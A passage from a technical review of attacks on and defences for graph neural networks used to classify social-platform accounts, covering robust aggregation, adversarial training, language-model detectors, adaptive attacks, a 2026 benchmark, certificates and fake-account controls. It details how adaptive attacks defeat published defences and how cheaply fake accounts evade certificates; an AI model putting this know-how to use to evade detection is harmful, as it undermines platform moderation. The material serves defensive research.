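A model can also limit the harm from an extreme neighbour, without judging whether the link is genuine, by using the median instead of the average. In the averaging example, the scores +1, +1, +1, +1 and −10 have an average of −1.2 but a median of +1.

An ordinary median is awkward for a GNN because nodes have many attributes, and training needs a function that changes smoothly. The Soft Medoid of Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann is a weighted average in which each value's weight falls with its total distance from the others:

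$$\mathrm{weight}_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \|x_i - x_j\|\Big)$$

In the example, each +1 has a total distance of 11 from the other values, and the −10 has a total distance of 44. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly this difference counts.

| Rule | Result for +1, +1, +1, +1, −10 |
|---|---|
| Average | −1.20 |
| Soft Medoid, $T = 100$ | −0.68 |
| Soft Medoid, $T = 10$ | +0.90 |
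| Soft Medoid, $T = 1$ | +1.00 |
| Median | +1.00 |

The Soft Medoid has the best possible breakdown point, 1/2. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann report that it improved robustness to changed links by up to 450% relative to earlier methods, and by up to 700% for links at low-degree nodes. Relative gains this large can start from a very low base.

The formula compares every pair of neighbours, so a node with 1,000 neighbours requires about 500,000 distance calculations. The later Soft Median of Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues takes the median of each attribute separately, then weights each neighbour by its distance from the resulting point. It requires 1,000 distance calculations for the same node and has the same breakdown point for large neighbourhoods.

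Neither rule protects against a majority of false accounts. To flip the node with three genuine neighbours, an attacker needs five accounts at −1 with either a median or an average. For a node with a single genuine neighbour, three are enough. The median removes the advantage of extreme scores but does not increase the number of ordinary accounts an attacker needs.

Ignoring outliers can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. Suppose an account and three of its neighbours score +0.1, and its fourth neighbour scores −5 because moderators have already found it to be part of a spam ring. The average is −0.92, which correctly suggests a fake account, but the median is +0.1. A defender has to choose a temperature that discounts false outliers without discounting too many true ones.

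### Bounding the weights

If an attacker changes a node's attributes by a vector of length $r$, a layer's weight matrix $W$ can stretch that change to a length of at most $s_1 r$, where $s_1$ is the largest singular value of $W$. Keeping $s_1$ small therefore limits the effect of the attack. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) uses this reasoning in GCORN, a GCN whose weight matrices stay close to orthonormal, so all their singular values are close to 1.

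A standard way to move a matrix towards this state is to repeat the update

$$W \leftarrow W + \tfrac{1}{2}\,W\,(I - W^\top W),$$

which changes each singular value $s$ to $s(3 - s^2)/2$. Values of 1.2 and 0.8 become 0.94 and 0.94 after one update, and 0.99 and 1.00 after two. The extra cost comes from a few matrix multiplications in each training step, and these do not depend on the number of links.

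Orthonormal weights stretch no direction that the layer uses more than another, so the attacker has no especially sensitive direction to target. Shrinking all the weights would not achieve the same thing because, as Mafi and colleagues point out, it reduces the attack's effect and the gap between classes by the same factor. If a score of +2 falls by 3 under attack, halving the weights turns this into a score of +1 that falls by 1.5, and the prediction still flips. The drawback of orthonormal weights is that the layer cannot emphasise one informative combination of attributes over another, which could lower accuracy on clean data.

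Abbahaddou and colleagues tested GCORN against random noise, PGD and Nettack, after rescaling the attributes so that they could vary continuously. GCORN is designed to resist small changes in attributes. A completely rewritten profile may change the attribute vector so much that the bound no longer protects the prediction, and a false link adds a neighbour whose attributes may be ordinary.

Abbahaddou's thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2025), also describes RobustCRF, which corrects a trained model's predictions on the assumption that very similar inputs should have similar outputs. It works with any GNN and needs no retraining, which would suit a platform that cannot easily replace its model, but it adds computation to every prediction.

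### Training against attacks

*Adversarial training* exposes the model to attacks while it learns. For changes to attributes, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\Delta X\|_F \le \delta} \; L\big(f_\theta(A, X + \Delta X),\, y\big).$$

The inner maximisation finds the most harmful change within the budget, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand it. The library *DeepRobust* (2020) alternates between the two steps and can apply them to links or attributes separately. Finding the change with $k$ steps of PGD multiplies the computation in each training step by roughly $k$.

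Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a good result in such an experiment may come from memorisation. In the usual setting for citation graphs, called *transductive*, the training graph contains the test nodes without their labels. If the attack comes after training, a defender could store the predictions for the clean graph and return them whatever the attacker changes. This defence would get a perfect robustness score but would be useless for a new account. Lei and colleagues therefore test evasion attacks only on nodes that were absent from training (the *inductive* setting) and keep the transductive setting for poisoning.

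SepAT, the defence that Mafi and colleagues derived from their attack on attributes, avoids the cost of the inner search. Their formula gives the most harmful change $\Delta X^*$ for a GCN without ReLUs directly from the node degrees and the weights. SepAT recalculates it at each step and penalises the model if its output moves when the attributes shift in either direction along it:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\|W_0\|_F^2 + \frac{\alpha}{|V_L|}\sum_{u \in V_L}\;\sum_{s \in \{+,-\}} \big\|f_\theta(A, X + s\,\Delta X^*)_u - f_\theta(A, X)_u\big\|_2^2$$

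$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, the second term discourages large weights, and $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes. The penalty covers both directions because ReLUs make the model respond differently to a change and its opposite. The table gives percentage accuracy with and without SepAT.

| Graph | Clean, ordinary GCN | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, ordinary GCN | Attacked, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
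| Cora | 82.7 | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
| CiteSeer | 69.9 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 |
| PubMed | 78.1 | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

The gain on Cora is large and clean accuracy falls only a little, but the defended model still gets most papers wrong under attack. A model that gave every paper the most common subject would score about 30%. On PubMed, SepAT lowers accuracy without an attack by slightly more than it raises accuracy under one. Mafi and colleagues attribute the poor result to the defence covering only one direction of change, while most of the damage on that graph comes from how the attack spreads over the nodes.

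SepAT was evaluated only against the attack from which it was derived. PGD can move attributes in other directions, and on PubMed it damaged an undefended GCN more than that attack did. The experiment also appears to use the transductive setting with an attack after training, the combination that Gosch, Geisler and colleagues warned about. SepAT does not store predictions, but a test on unseen nodes would give better evidence of its value on a platform where new accounts arrive constantly.

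### Language models as detectors

A language model can compare the meaning of two texts, whereas GCN-Jaccard only counts shared words, so two papers that discuss the same subject in different vocabularies might keep their link. Lei and colleagues cite GraphEdit, RLLMGNN and LangGSL as systems in which a language model repairs the graph before a GNN uses it. One call per link is practical for Cora, which has about 5,000 links, but not for LinkedIn, which has hundreds of billions, so a platform would need a filter that requires less computation to select the links worth checking. A language model also cannot identify a plausible biography as false, and attackers can tailor the text they write to evade detection.

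Lei and colleagues use the language model for both detection and classification in their own defence, SFT-auto. They wanted a single model that resists both false texts and false links, since most existing models resist only one. Adding noise to the training texts helped against false texts, and adding noise to the links helped against false links, but combining the two did not help against both.

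SFT-auto learns from three kinds of example. The first is an ordinary node with its neighbours. The second is a node with text from a different class, and the model learns to label that node as attacked. The third is a node whose text is missing, so the model has to classify it from its neighbours.

At prediction time, the language model first decides whether the node's text looks false. If so, it classifies the node again from its neighbours' texts alone. Otherwise, the system checks the links and marks the node as attacked if its text has a cosine similarity below 0.5 with more than half of its neighbours' texts. It then removes the dissimilar neighbours and classifies the node from the rest.

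SFT-auto held up more evenly against the two kinds of attack than the other models tested. When Lei and colleagues replaced its language model with a GCN, the defence performed much worse, especially at detecting false texts, where the language model did 6 to 17 times better. SFT-auto needs at most 1.3 times as many training examples as the same language model without the defence, and prediction takes at most twice as long. However, each node still requires a pass through a model with seven billion parameters, which takes far more computation than a GNN.

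The detector was trained and tested on very similar examples, in which a text is replaced with one that does not fit the node's class. Subtler false text might be harder to detect. The rule for links is triggered only when more than half of a node's neighbours are dissimilar, so a node with ten similar neighbours can gain ten dissimilar ones without triggering it. If an attacker also controls the neighbours, a group of fake accounts with consistent biographies could pass both checks.

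### Which attack surfaces remain exposed

The table compares the defences with the parts of a platform that an outsider can influence or observe.

| Surface | Defences that apply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Text and profile fields | GCORN, adversarial training and SepAT for small changes to vectors; SFT-auto for rewritten texts | Large changes that remain plausible; false texts that agree with false neighbours |
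| Links | GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN, KCES, median-like aggregation | False links between similar nodes; graphs with low homophily; nodes with few links; false answers on learning platforms |
| New accounts | The same defences as for links | Profiles copied from genuine users; enough accounts to form a majority around the target |
| Labels | None directly | False reports, ratings and answers, because every defence here still trains on the labels it receives |
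| Data kept for retraining | GNNGuard, Pro-GNN, KCES and the training strategies of Ai and colleagues, all tested on poisoned links | Poisoned texts and labels; backdoors whose triggers look ordinary |
| Visible outputs | None | Copying the model; inferring private links or whose data it was trained on |

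## Do the defences hold up under testing and proof?

Most published defences lose much of their advantage when the attacker tailors the attack to the defence. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues showed this in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, a conference paper from late 2022. Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 defences into categories and chose seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category.

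Researchers had normally tested a defence by computing an attack on an undefended GCN and then running the defended model on the altered graph. This measures whether the defence stops attacks designed for a different model. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack with it in mind. In this study, the attacker also knew the model's weights and all of its data.

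### Building an attack for each defence

The adaptive attacker considers only false links between nodes similar enough to pass GCN-Jaccard's filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues had a first working version of this attack after half an hour.

GCN-SVD, which keeps only the broadest patterns in the links, took them three days. Nettack works poorly against it because the defence filters out many of the links that Nettack adds. Gradients don't help much either, because they are unstable when they pass through the singular values. For the attacker's calculation, the researchers therefore replaced the low-rank step with an approximation:

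$$\mathrm{LR}(A + \Delta A) \approx \mathrm{LR}(A) + \Delta A \odot S$$

LR is the low-rank step, $\Delta A$ holds the attacker's changes, and $S$ weights each possible link by how well it fits the main patterns of the original graph. This weighting steers the attack towards links that the defence will keep. Changing only 2% of the links in Cora-ML, or about 160, reduced GCN-SVD's accuracy to below 24%.

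Defences that cut links below a threshold cause a different problem, because a cut link has no effect on the prediction. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the attacker learns nothing from it. The researchers switched off such filters while searching for harmful links and restored them to measure the damage. Deleting genuine links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, probably because GNNGuard can ignore a suspicious neighbour but cannot restore a missing one.

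The first attacks on Pro-GNN worked only if the defender trained with the same random starting values as the attacker. To avoid this, the researchers trained several copies of Pro-GNN with different starting values and used a randomly chosen copy at each step of the attack. They left out the low-rank term when training these copies, and started one attack from changes that had already worked on an ordinary GCN.

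### How much robustness disappeared

To compare models over many budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy $c(b)$ under the strongest attack with budget $b$. For attacks on the whole graph, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy $a$ of a model that ignores links:

$$\int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a\big)\,db$$

The upper limit $b_0$ is the budget at which the defended model becomes no better than the model without links, so the defender no longer benefits from using the graph.

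On average, adaptive attacks reduced the measured robustness by 40%, which is different from a fall in accuracy of 40 percentage points. Suppose a defence starts at 83% accuracy, a model without links scores 62%, and the defence's accuracy falls in a straight line as the attack budget grows. If an ordinary attack must change 10% of the links to bring accuracy down to 62% and an adaptive attack needs to change only 6%, the area under the accuracy curve, and so the measured robustness, shrinks by 40%.

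Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. GRAND and the tested version of the Soft Median kept some robustness in some settings, though less than their developers had reported. GRAND trains a model to make consistent predictions across copies of the data with randomly deleted attributes. Poor settings are unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers tuned each defence to resist adaptive attacks without losing accuracy on clean data, and also tuned the GCN used for comparison.

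They published the altered graphs so that other researchers could use them as a quick test. A new defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing on all of them proves little. GCN-SVD, for example, would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs made to attack it.

The experiments used two citation graphs and mostly tested changes to links. Attacks on single nodes could make up to twice as many changes as the target had links, and the results of Gosch and colleagues suggest that such large changes can alter the right answer for that node. This affects the defences and the undefended GCN alike, so it does not explain why the defences did no better.

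### The 2026 benchmark

Results can also be unreliable because researchers often compare attacks using different data splits, untuned models and different kinds of target. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) used one procedure to run six published attacks and a simple baseline of their own against four undefended GNNs and nine defences.

The study reports 453,461 experiments, counting every training run as one. Its breakdown adds up to about 433,000, apparently because the total includes 14,151 model configurations and 6,750 planned runs that were not carried out. More than three quarters of the runs were used to choose model settings, a step many earlier studies skipped. This tuning changed an attack's success rate by about five percentage points on average, and by up to 19 points.

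The six datasets are the citation graphs Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, a larger citation graph of 169,343 papers, and two graphs of linked Wikipedia pages, Squirrel and Chameleon. The attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, so most of the attacks rely on a surrogate model. Each run has 50 target nodes: the 10 with the most links, the 10 with the fewest, the 10 the model classifies most confidently, the 10 it classifies least confidently, and 10 chosen at random.

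The model had classified every target correctly before the attack, so an evasion attack that changes no predictions scores zero. This avoids the problem in the fake-news studies, which counted existing errors as successful attacks. The poisoning results may still include changes the attack didn't cause, because retraining alone can change some predictions.

The table shows the percentage of targets that the model misclassified after an evasion attack changed one link.

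| Graph | GCN, published attacks | GCN, simple baseline | GNNGuard, published attacks | GNNGuard, simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 26–32 | 13 | 7–8 | 6 |
| CiteSeer | 23–35 | 15 | 3–5 | 5 |
| PubMed | 30–36 | 11 | 3–4 | 7 |

The 32% on Cora is far below the roughly 80% that Chen and colleagues reached by exhaustive search, partly because these attackers had to choose one link without access to the model. The targets also differ, and because 20 of the 50 have unusually many or few links, the 32% does not estimate the share of Cora papers whose classification an attacker could change.

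### Larger budgets and other defences

With five changed links, attacks succeeded much more often against every defence. The next table gives the average percentage of misclassified targets across all seven attacks, with evasion and poisoning combined. The last column covers Squirrel and Chameleon, where linked pages often belong to different classes.

| Defence | Citation graphs, 1 change | Citation graphs, 5 changes | Low homophily, 1 change |
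|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of undefended models) | 28 | 52 | 34 |
| GNNGuard | 5 | 18 | 16 |
| RUNG | 19 | 33 | 7 |
| GARNET | 19 | 45 | 19 |
| GRAND | 20 | 41 | 5 |
| GCORN | 21 | 35 | 17 |
| ElasticGNN | 23 | 44 | 19 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 25 | 51 | Not tested |
| RobustGCN | 29 | 56 | 29 |

RUNG and ElasticGNN change how the model aggregates neighbours to reduce the influence of a few very different neighbours. GARNET rebuilds the graph from its main patterns and removes unimportant links. RobustGCN represents each node as a probability distribution and gives uncertain values less weight.

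GNNGuard was clearly the best defence on the citation graphs. GCN-Jaccard and RobustGCN gave little or no protection there, even though none of the published attacks targeted them specifically. The averages for GCORN and RUNG leave out PubMed, where a single training run took more than an hour, compared with about four seconds for GNNGuard. GCORN's extra calculations involve only its weight matrices, so its slowness may come from an inefficient implementation.

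Among the undefended models, GraphSAGE resisted attacks best on the citation graphs. Averaged over all five budgets, Nettack's poisoning attacks succeeded on 48% of targets against GraphSAGE, compared with 53% to 57% against the other three models.

### Where linked nodes often differ

The ranking of attacks changed on the Wikipedia graphs. Nettack, the strongest attack on the citation graphs, changed only 2% to 3% of a GCN's predictions with a single link at prediction time, while PR-BCD changed 70% on Squirrel and 58% on Chameleon. Testing a defence on Squirrel with Nettack alone would have made even an undefended GCN look safe.

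GNNGuard's 16% in the last column is an average of two results. Attackers succeeded against 31% of targets on Squirrel but none on Chameleon, because GNNGuard had removed every link in the Chameleon graph. This discarded the information that was the reason for using a GNN. Changes to links cannot affect a model that uses no links, so the Chameleon result does not show that GNNGuard can tell false links from genuine ones.

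In an appendix, Ngo and colleagues misinterpret the direction of some of these results. Their tables report how often attacks succeeded, so a lower number is better for the defender, but they describe GRAND's fall under evasion from 19% on the citation graphs to 3% on the Wikipedia graphs as a sharp deterioration. In the main text, they read the numbers correctly and conclude that the defences resisted attacks better on the Wikipedia graphs. The exception was NoisyGNN, the ninth defence, where attacks on the Wikipedia graphs succeeded against 54% of targets, a higher rate than for the undefended models.

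Attacks on RUNG had the lowest success rates under evasion, below 3% for every attack with one changed link. Under poisoning, the rates rose to between 6% and 21%. A defence that resists changes made to the graph after training may therefore still be vulnerable when it trains on false links.

### How the choice of targets affects the result

Attacks look more successful when researchers leave well-connected nodes out of the test. Many studies follow the original Nettack experiments, which selected targets by the model's confidence or at random, but not by degree (the number of connections a node has). When Ngo and colleagues compared the two approaches, selecting targets by degree lowered success rates by an average of 7 percentage points on Cora, 8 on CiteSeer and 15 on PubMed. The largest differences, around 26 points, occurred when PR-BCD attacked a GCN on PubMed with three changes.

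The table shows the average percentage of nodes that the four undefended models misclassified under Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD. FGA flips the links with the most harmful gradients. These averages presumably include attacks that made more than one change, since single changes succeeded much less often.

| Links the target has | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
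| 7 | 50 | 31 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

Ngo and colleagues conclude that well-connected nodes are inherently more robust, and that existing attacks may matter less on real networks, where nodes have more links on average. But they give the attacker a fixed number of changes, which favours nodes with many links. Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget in proportion to a node's number of links, and found that the number of changes needed to flip the node usually grew in proportion too. An attacker can therefore still flip a popular account by adding more links.

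### A baseline that needs no model

Ngo and colleagues call their simple baseline L¹D-RND. For each change, it randomly picks whether to add or remove one of the target's links. To add a link, it randomly samples other nodes and connects the target to the one with the most links. To remove a link, it samples the target's neighbours and disconnects the one with the largest sum of its own and its neighbours' attributes. It uses no surrogate, gradients or labels. Attacking 50 targets on Cora with one change each took 0.17 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for Nettack.

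The baseline was the weakest attack against undefended models on the citation graphs, but it did surprisingly well against defences. Under evasion, it had the highest success rate of the seven attacks in 19 of 45 combinations of graph, defended model and budget. It was the best attack in 26 of 30 tests against GRAND on the citation graphs.

One possible explanation is that the published attacks choose links to exploit a particular surrogate, usually an undefended GCN. A defence may block those links but remain vulnerable to others. If so, GRAND's average of 20% in the table reflects how poorly the other attacks suited it more than how robust it is. An attacker who knew that GRAND was in use would probably do better than a method that decides at random.

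Ordinary users can also carry out part of the baseline. Someone who wants to change how a platform classifies their account can use follower counts, which are often public, to find a popular account and follow it. This may not fool a real detector, since many genuine users follow popular accounts too.

### Why the benchmark cannot settle the question

The benchmark leaves out attacks designed to get around each defence. Ngo and colleagues argue that in practice neither side usually knows the other's method. This is reasonable for estimating what an uninformed attacker could do, but GNNGuard's 5% is therefore not a worst case. In the 2022 tests, where the attacker knew the defence, GNNGuard was not among the defences that kept a clear advantage over an ordinary GCN.

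They did test one version of PR-BCD that optimises its changes directly against the defended model, and report only marginal differences from the version that uses a surrogate. This does not contradict the earlier study by Mujkanovic and colleagues, which found that running an existing attack on a defended model is often not enough, because filters and unstable calculations hide the useful gradients. Its stronger results came from working around those obstacles one defence at a time.

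A platform that keeps its defence secret may get some of the protection that the benchmark measured. How long this lasts depends on whether attackers can identify the defence, and the best-known defences are few enough for them to try in turn.

Neither study gives much evidence about graphs of a platform's size. On the citation graph with 169,343 papers, Ngo and colleagues could complete tests of only three attacks and two models within their limit of 120 hours per run. They tested no defences on it. The graph's size made some attacks impractical, as FGA needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory and Nettack took about 20 minutes per target. But SGA, which works on the small part of the graph around its target, remained fast. With five changes at prediction time, it flipped 59% of a GCN's targets and 71% of GraphSAGE's.

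### Certificates based on random noise

Failed attacks do not prove that a prediction is safe, because a stronger attack may exist. A *robustness certificate* proves that no change within a stated budget can alter a particular prediction. The benchmark did not cover certificates because most of the defences it tested do not provide them.

*Randomised smoothing* classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and returns the most common answer. Suppose that in each copy, every pair of nodes has a probability $p$, below one half, of being flipped, which means adding the link if it is absent and removing it if it is present. If an attacker changes $r$ pairs, the probability of generating any particular copy rises by a factor of at most $((1-p)/p)^r$. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives a copy of the original graph any class other than the most common one. After the attack, this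 probability is at most

$$q\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^r,$$

and the smoothed prediction cannot change while this is below one half. With $p = 0.2$, each changed pair multiplies the limit by 4. If $q$ is 5%, one change can raise it to at most 20%, so the prediction is safe. Two changes could raise it to 80%, so this bound gives no guarantee.

The noise needed for such a guarantee can ruin the graph. Flipping a fifth of Cora's 3.7 million node pairs would add more than 700,000 random links to about 5,000 real ones. One solution is to make random additions much rarer than random deletions.

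In *AGNNCert*, Li and Wang (2025) describe existing smoothing certificates for GNNs as probabilistic. The defender cannot classify every possible copy of a graph, so they estimate $q$ from a random sample, which leaves a small chance that the estimate, and therefore the certificate, is wrong.

### Certificates based on a vote

Li and Wang avoid this uncertainty by dividing the graph according to a fixed rule. They number the nodes and use a hash function $h$, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. It assigns the link between nodes $u$ and $v$ to one of $T$ groups:

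$$i_{uv} = h(u, v) \bmod T + 1$$

This produces $T$ subgraphs. Each contains all the nodes and their attributes but only one group of links. The GNN classifies the target once in every subgraph, and the class with the most votes is the final prediction. Because each link belongs to only one subgraph, adding or deleting a link can change at most one vote.

Let $c_a$ be the number of votes for the winning class and $c_b$ the number for the runner-up. One changed vote can narrow the gap by two, so the prediction survives any

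$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $t$ is 0 if the winning class would also win a tie and 1 if it would not.

Suppose 60 subgraphs vote 41 to 19 that an account is genuine. After 10 changed links, the worst possible result is 31 to 29, and the account still counts as genuine. An eleventh change can produce a tie at 30 to 30. Li and Wang resolve ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so the prediction is guaranteed to survive the eleventh change only if "genuine" has a lower number than "fake". The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, so an adaptive attack that stays within the budget cannot break it.

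The certificate guarantees only that the prediction will stay the same. If the account in the example is actually fake, the prediction is wrong and will stay wrong after up to 10 changes.

Under this rule, a single fake account with 11 links could overturn the vote, because each link may fall into a different subgraph. Li and Wang therefore propose a second way to divide the graph. They split each link into two directed links and place all the links that lead out of a node in the same subgraph. An account can then pass information to others in only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote about another account, however many links it has. In the example, the prediction would stay the same if any 10 fake accounts were added.

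Neither version's proof covers a target who rewrites their own profile, which matters on a social platform. The proofs rely on the fact that a node without links cannot affect other nodes, but the target's own attributes are in every subgraph, so changing them could change all 60 votes at once. Li and Wang nevertheless state their result for any target.

Renumbering the nodes can change the predictions too, because the hash function then puts the links into different groups. An ordinary GNN's predictions don't depend on how the nodes are numbered. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025), which applies voting to explanations as well as predictions, describes this side effect. A platform could avoid it by giving each account a permanent number.

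### What a budget of 200 changes means

Li and Wang report a *certified accuracy* of about 70% for node classification with 200 changes. For about 70% of the test nodes, the prediction is correct and provably stays correct under any 200 changes of the kinds they count. The remaining 30% includes nodes that the model already got wrong and nodes where the gap between the votes was too small to guarantee the prediction. For classifying whole graphs, certified accuracy was about 60% with 10 changes.

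Two hundred changes is far more than the five in the 2026 benchmark, but the number is less impressive because the votes that decide the result don't use the paper's links. To withstand 200 changes, the winning class needs a lead of at least 400 votes, so there must be at least 400 subgraphs. A paper with four links has a link in at most four of them. In the other 396 or more, the GNN classifies the paper from its own attributes alone, so it gives the same answer every time.

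The same is true for any node with fewer than 200 links. With 400 or more subgraphs, the vote always matches the answer the GNN would give if the node had no links. This prediction withstands false links because it doesn't depend on genuine ones either. In the example with 60 subgraphs, a vote of 41 to 19 requires the account to have at least 19 links. Using fewer subgraphs would leave more links in each one, but $T$ subgraphs can certify at most $T/2$ changes.

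A certificate this large can also cover wrong predictions, because adding 200 links may change the correct answer. Gosch and colleagues found that much smaller changes can do this.

The certificate gives no guarantee once an attacker exceeds its budget of 200 accounts. At 1.3 cents each, the price that NATO StratCom COE paid on X, an attacker could buy that many for about €2.60.

Li and Wang also applied the method to a graph of 2 million Amazon products with 51 million links and considered the increase in computation acceptable. The model still has to classify each node once per subgraph, so a platform would have to decide whether hundreds of extra predictions per account are justified by a guarantee that may come from ignoring most of the graph.

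### Certificates against poisoning

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, extend the voting defence to attacks on training data. Their method, PGNNCert, divides the training graph in the same way and trains a separate classifier on each subgraph. A false link enters the training data of only one classifier, so it can corrupt only one vote. This limits attacks such as Metattack, which work mainly by changing the weights a model learns.

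The formula for the number of changes is the same as before. If 60 classifiers vote 41 to 19, adding any 10 false links to the training graph does not change the prediction. The guarantee requires reproducible training, because a classifier must end up with the same weights if its data has not changed. The platform must also train 60 models instead of one, each on about a sixtieth of the links.

Li, Pang and colleagues report that the version of PGNNCert that keeps each node's outgoing links together significantly outperforms an earlier certified defence against injected nodes. They say PGNNCert covers arbitrary changes to links, nodes and attributes, but they assume the attacker does not add or remove labelled nodes.

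The guarantee does not cover labels. Every classifier trains on the same labelled nodes, so one false label enters the training data of all 60, and the vote does not limit its effect. The same is true of a labelled account's attributes. On a learning platform, where learners' own answers serve as labels, an attacker could therefore poison the model without using the certified budget.

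## What can a platform do beyond hardening the model?

A platform can make an attack slower and more expensive without changing its GNN. It can raise the price of an account, limit what each account can do, remove fake accounts early and keep doubtful data out of training. These controls matter even if the model has a robustness certificate, because an attacker with enough accounts can make more changes to the graph than the certificate covers.

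The best measurements of controls outside the model come from Facebook and Tuenti, once the largest social network in Spain, and mostly concern fake-account detection. The case for controls on training data and outputs is based more on reasoning from known attacks than on measurements.

### Raising the price of an account

Xu and colleagues report that Facebook removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration. Even so, abusive accounts made up an estimated 5% of monthly active users.

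Phone verification makes each account more expensive, especially in countries with costly SIM cards and photo-identification rules. Virtual numbers are cheap, but according to the University of Cambridge they often carry data that identifies the provider, and many platforms have learned to block them. Blocking them forces attackers to use physical SIM cards. This adds only a limited cost because a vendor can use one card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms.

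Governments can also restrict the supply of phone verifications. In April 2025, the United Kingdom became the first European country to outlaw SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards for this purpose. After Russia banned registration by third parties, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers but kept selling those with numbers from other countries.

The following calculation shows how the price of an account changes the budget an attack needs. All the prices and percentages in it are invented. Suppose an attack needs $k$ false neighbours that each count fully in the target's sum. An account costs $c$, a share $s$ of the accounts survives until the model reads the data, and the platform gives each new account a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The attack then costs

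$$\text{cost} = \frac{k}{w} \cdot \frac{c}{s}.$$

The table uses $k = 100$. Each row keeps the controls of the row above, except that the SIM check replaces the email check.

| Control (invented figures) | Price per account | Share surviving | Weight | Accounts to buy | Cost of attack | Full-weight neighbours for €100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address only | €0.05 | 80% | 1 | 125 | €6.25 | 1,600 |
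| Physical SIM card | €1 | 80% | 1 | 125 | €125 | 80 |
| Better detection | €1 | 20% | 1 | 500 | €500 | 20 |
| Less weight for new accounts | €1 | 20% | 0.25 | 2,000 | €2,000 | 5 |

The controls' effects multiply, making the attack 320 times as expensive. But an attacker can still buy the influence of five ordinary accounts for €100, which was enough to flip the node with three neighbours in the averaging example. Raising the cost of an attack therefore protects well-connected accounts better than newcomers. It also does little to stop someone who only wants to disguise an account they already own.

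### Slowing accounts down

A rate limit caps how many actions an account can take in a given time, so an attacker who wants more links needs more accounts or more days. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, 200 bots added about 9,100 links to the TwiBot-20 graph, or roughly 46 each. A limit of five new links a day would have stretched this over ten days, and the platform might have noticed the bots in that time. A limit would not have affected the simple bots in the fake-news experiment, which shared only one article each. Xu and colleagues point out that rate limits allow some abuse before an account crosses the threshold.

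A platform can also let the influence of a new account grow with age. One possible rule is

$$w = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{age in days}}{30}\right).$$

A three-day-old account then has a weight of 0.1, and flipping the node with three neighbours takes 41 such accounts instead of five. An attacker can avoid this by waiting a month, so the rule helps only if the platform finds many of the accounts before then.

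### Using links to find fake accounts

*SybilRank* is a method for finding fake accounts that have few links to real users. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), describe how it works. Moderators first confirm that a small set of accounts is real, and SybilRank divides a fixed amount of "trust" among them. In each round, every account passes all its trust to its friends in equal parts:

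$$T_{i}(v) = \sum_{u \text{ linked to } v} \frac{T_{i-1}(u)}{\text{number of } u\text{'s friends}}$$

For a network of $n$ accounts, SybilRank stops after a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. The lowest-ranked accounts are the most suspicious.

SybilRank has to stop early because trust eventually spreads everywhere. In an example from the paper, a single link joins five real accounts to four fake ones, and two of the real accounts start with 324 units of trust each. After four rounds, every real account has at least 30 units per friend and no fake account has more than 18. If the process continued indefinitely, every account would have 27 units per friend, and the ranking could not separate real accounts from fake ones.

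Cao and colleagues prove that if attackers make $g$ links to real users at random, and the real users are well connected to one another, the number of fakes that outrank real users grows at most in proportion to $g \log n$. To get more fakes past SybilRank, an attacker therefore has to persuade more real users to accept their requests, rather than just create more fakes.

Staff at Tuenti, which had 11 million users, checked 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the ranking and found that all were fake. Random samples suggested that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported. Cao and colleagues estimate that finding 180,000 fakes would take 570 hours of staff time with the ranking and 10,300 hours with user reports.

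Higher up the list, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because some fakes had befriended many real users. Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what share of them SybilRank found. SybilRank also became less accurate in simulations where fakes befriended people close to the trusted accounts.

A later method, *Integro*, deals with real users who accept requests from fakes. It uses account activity to predict who these users are and gives their links much less weight before trust spreads. Boshmaf (2016) reports that on Tuenti its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, was up to ten times SybilRank's. A tenfold gain is possible only where SybilRank's precision was 10% or lower, so it cannot apply to the bottom of the earlier ranking, where precision was about 90%.

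### Judging an account by its first requests

SybilRank is unsuitable for accounts that have just joined, but SybilEdge, the friend-request method in *Friend or Faux*, is designed for them. For each recipient $j$, Facebook's records give the chance that a fake or real sender would choose them ($r_j^F$ or $r_j^R$) and the chance that they would accept a request from each ($a_j^F$ or $a_j^R$). If $\pi$ is the share of new accounts that are fake, and recipients accept all the requests, the probability $p$ that the account is fake satisfies

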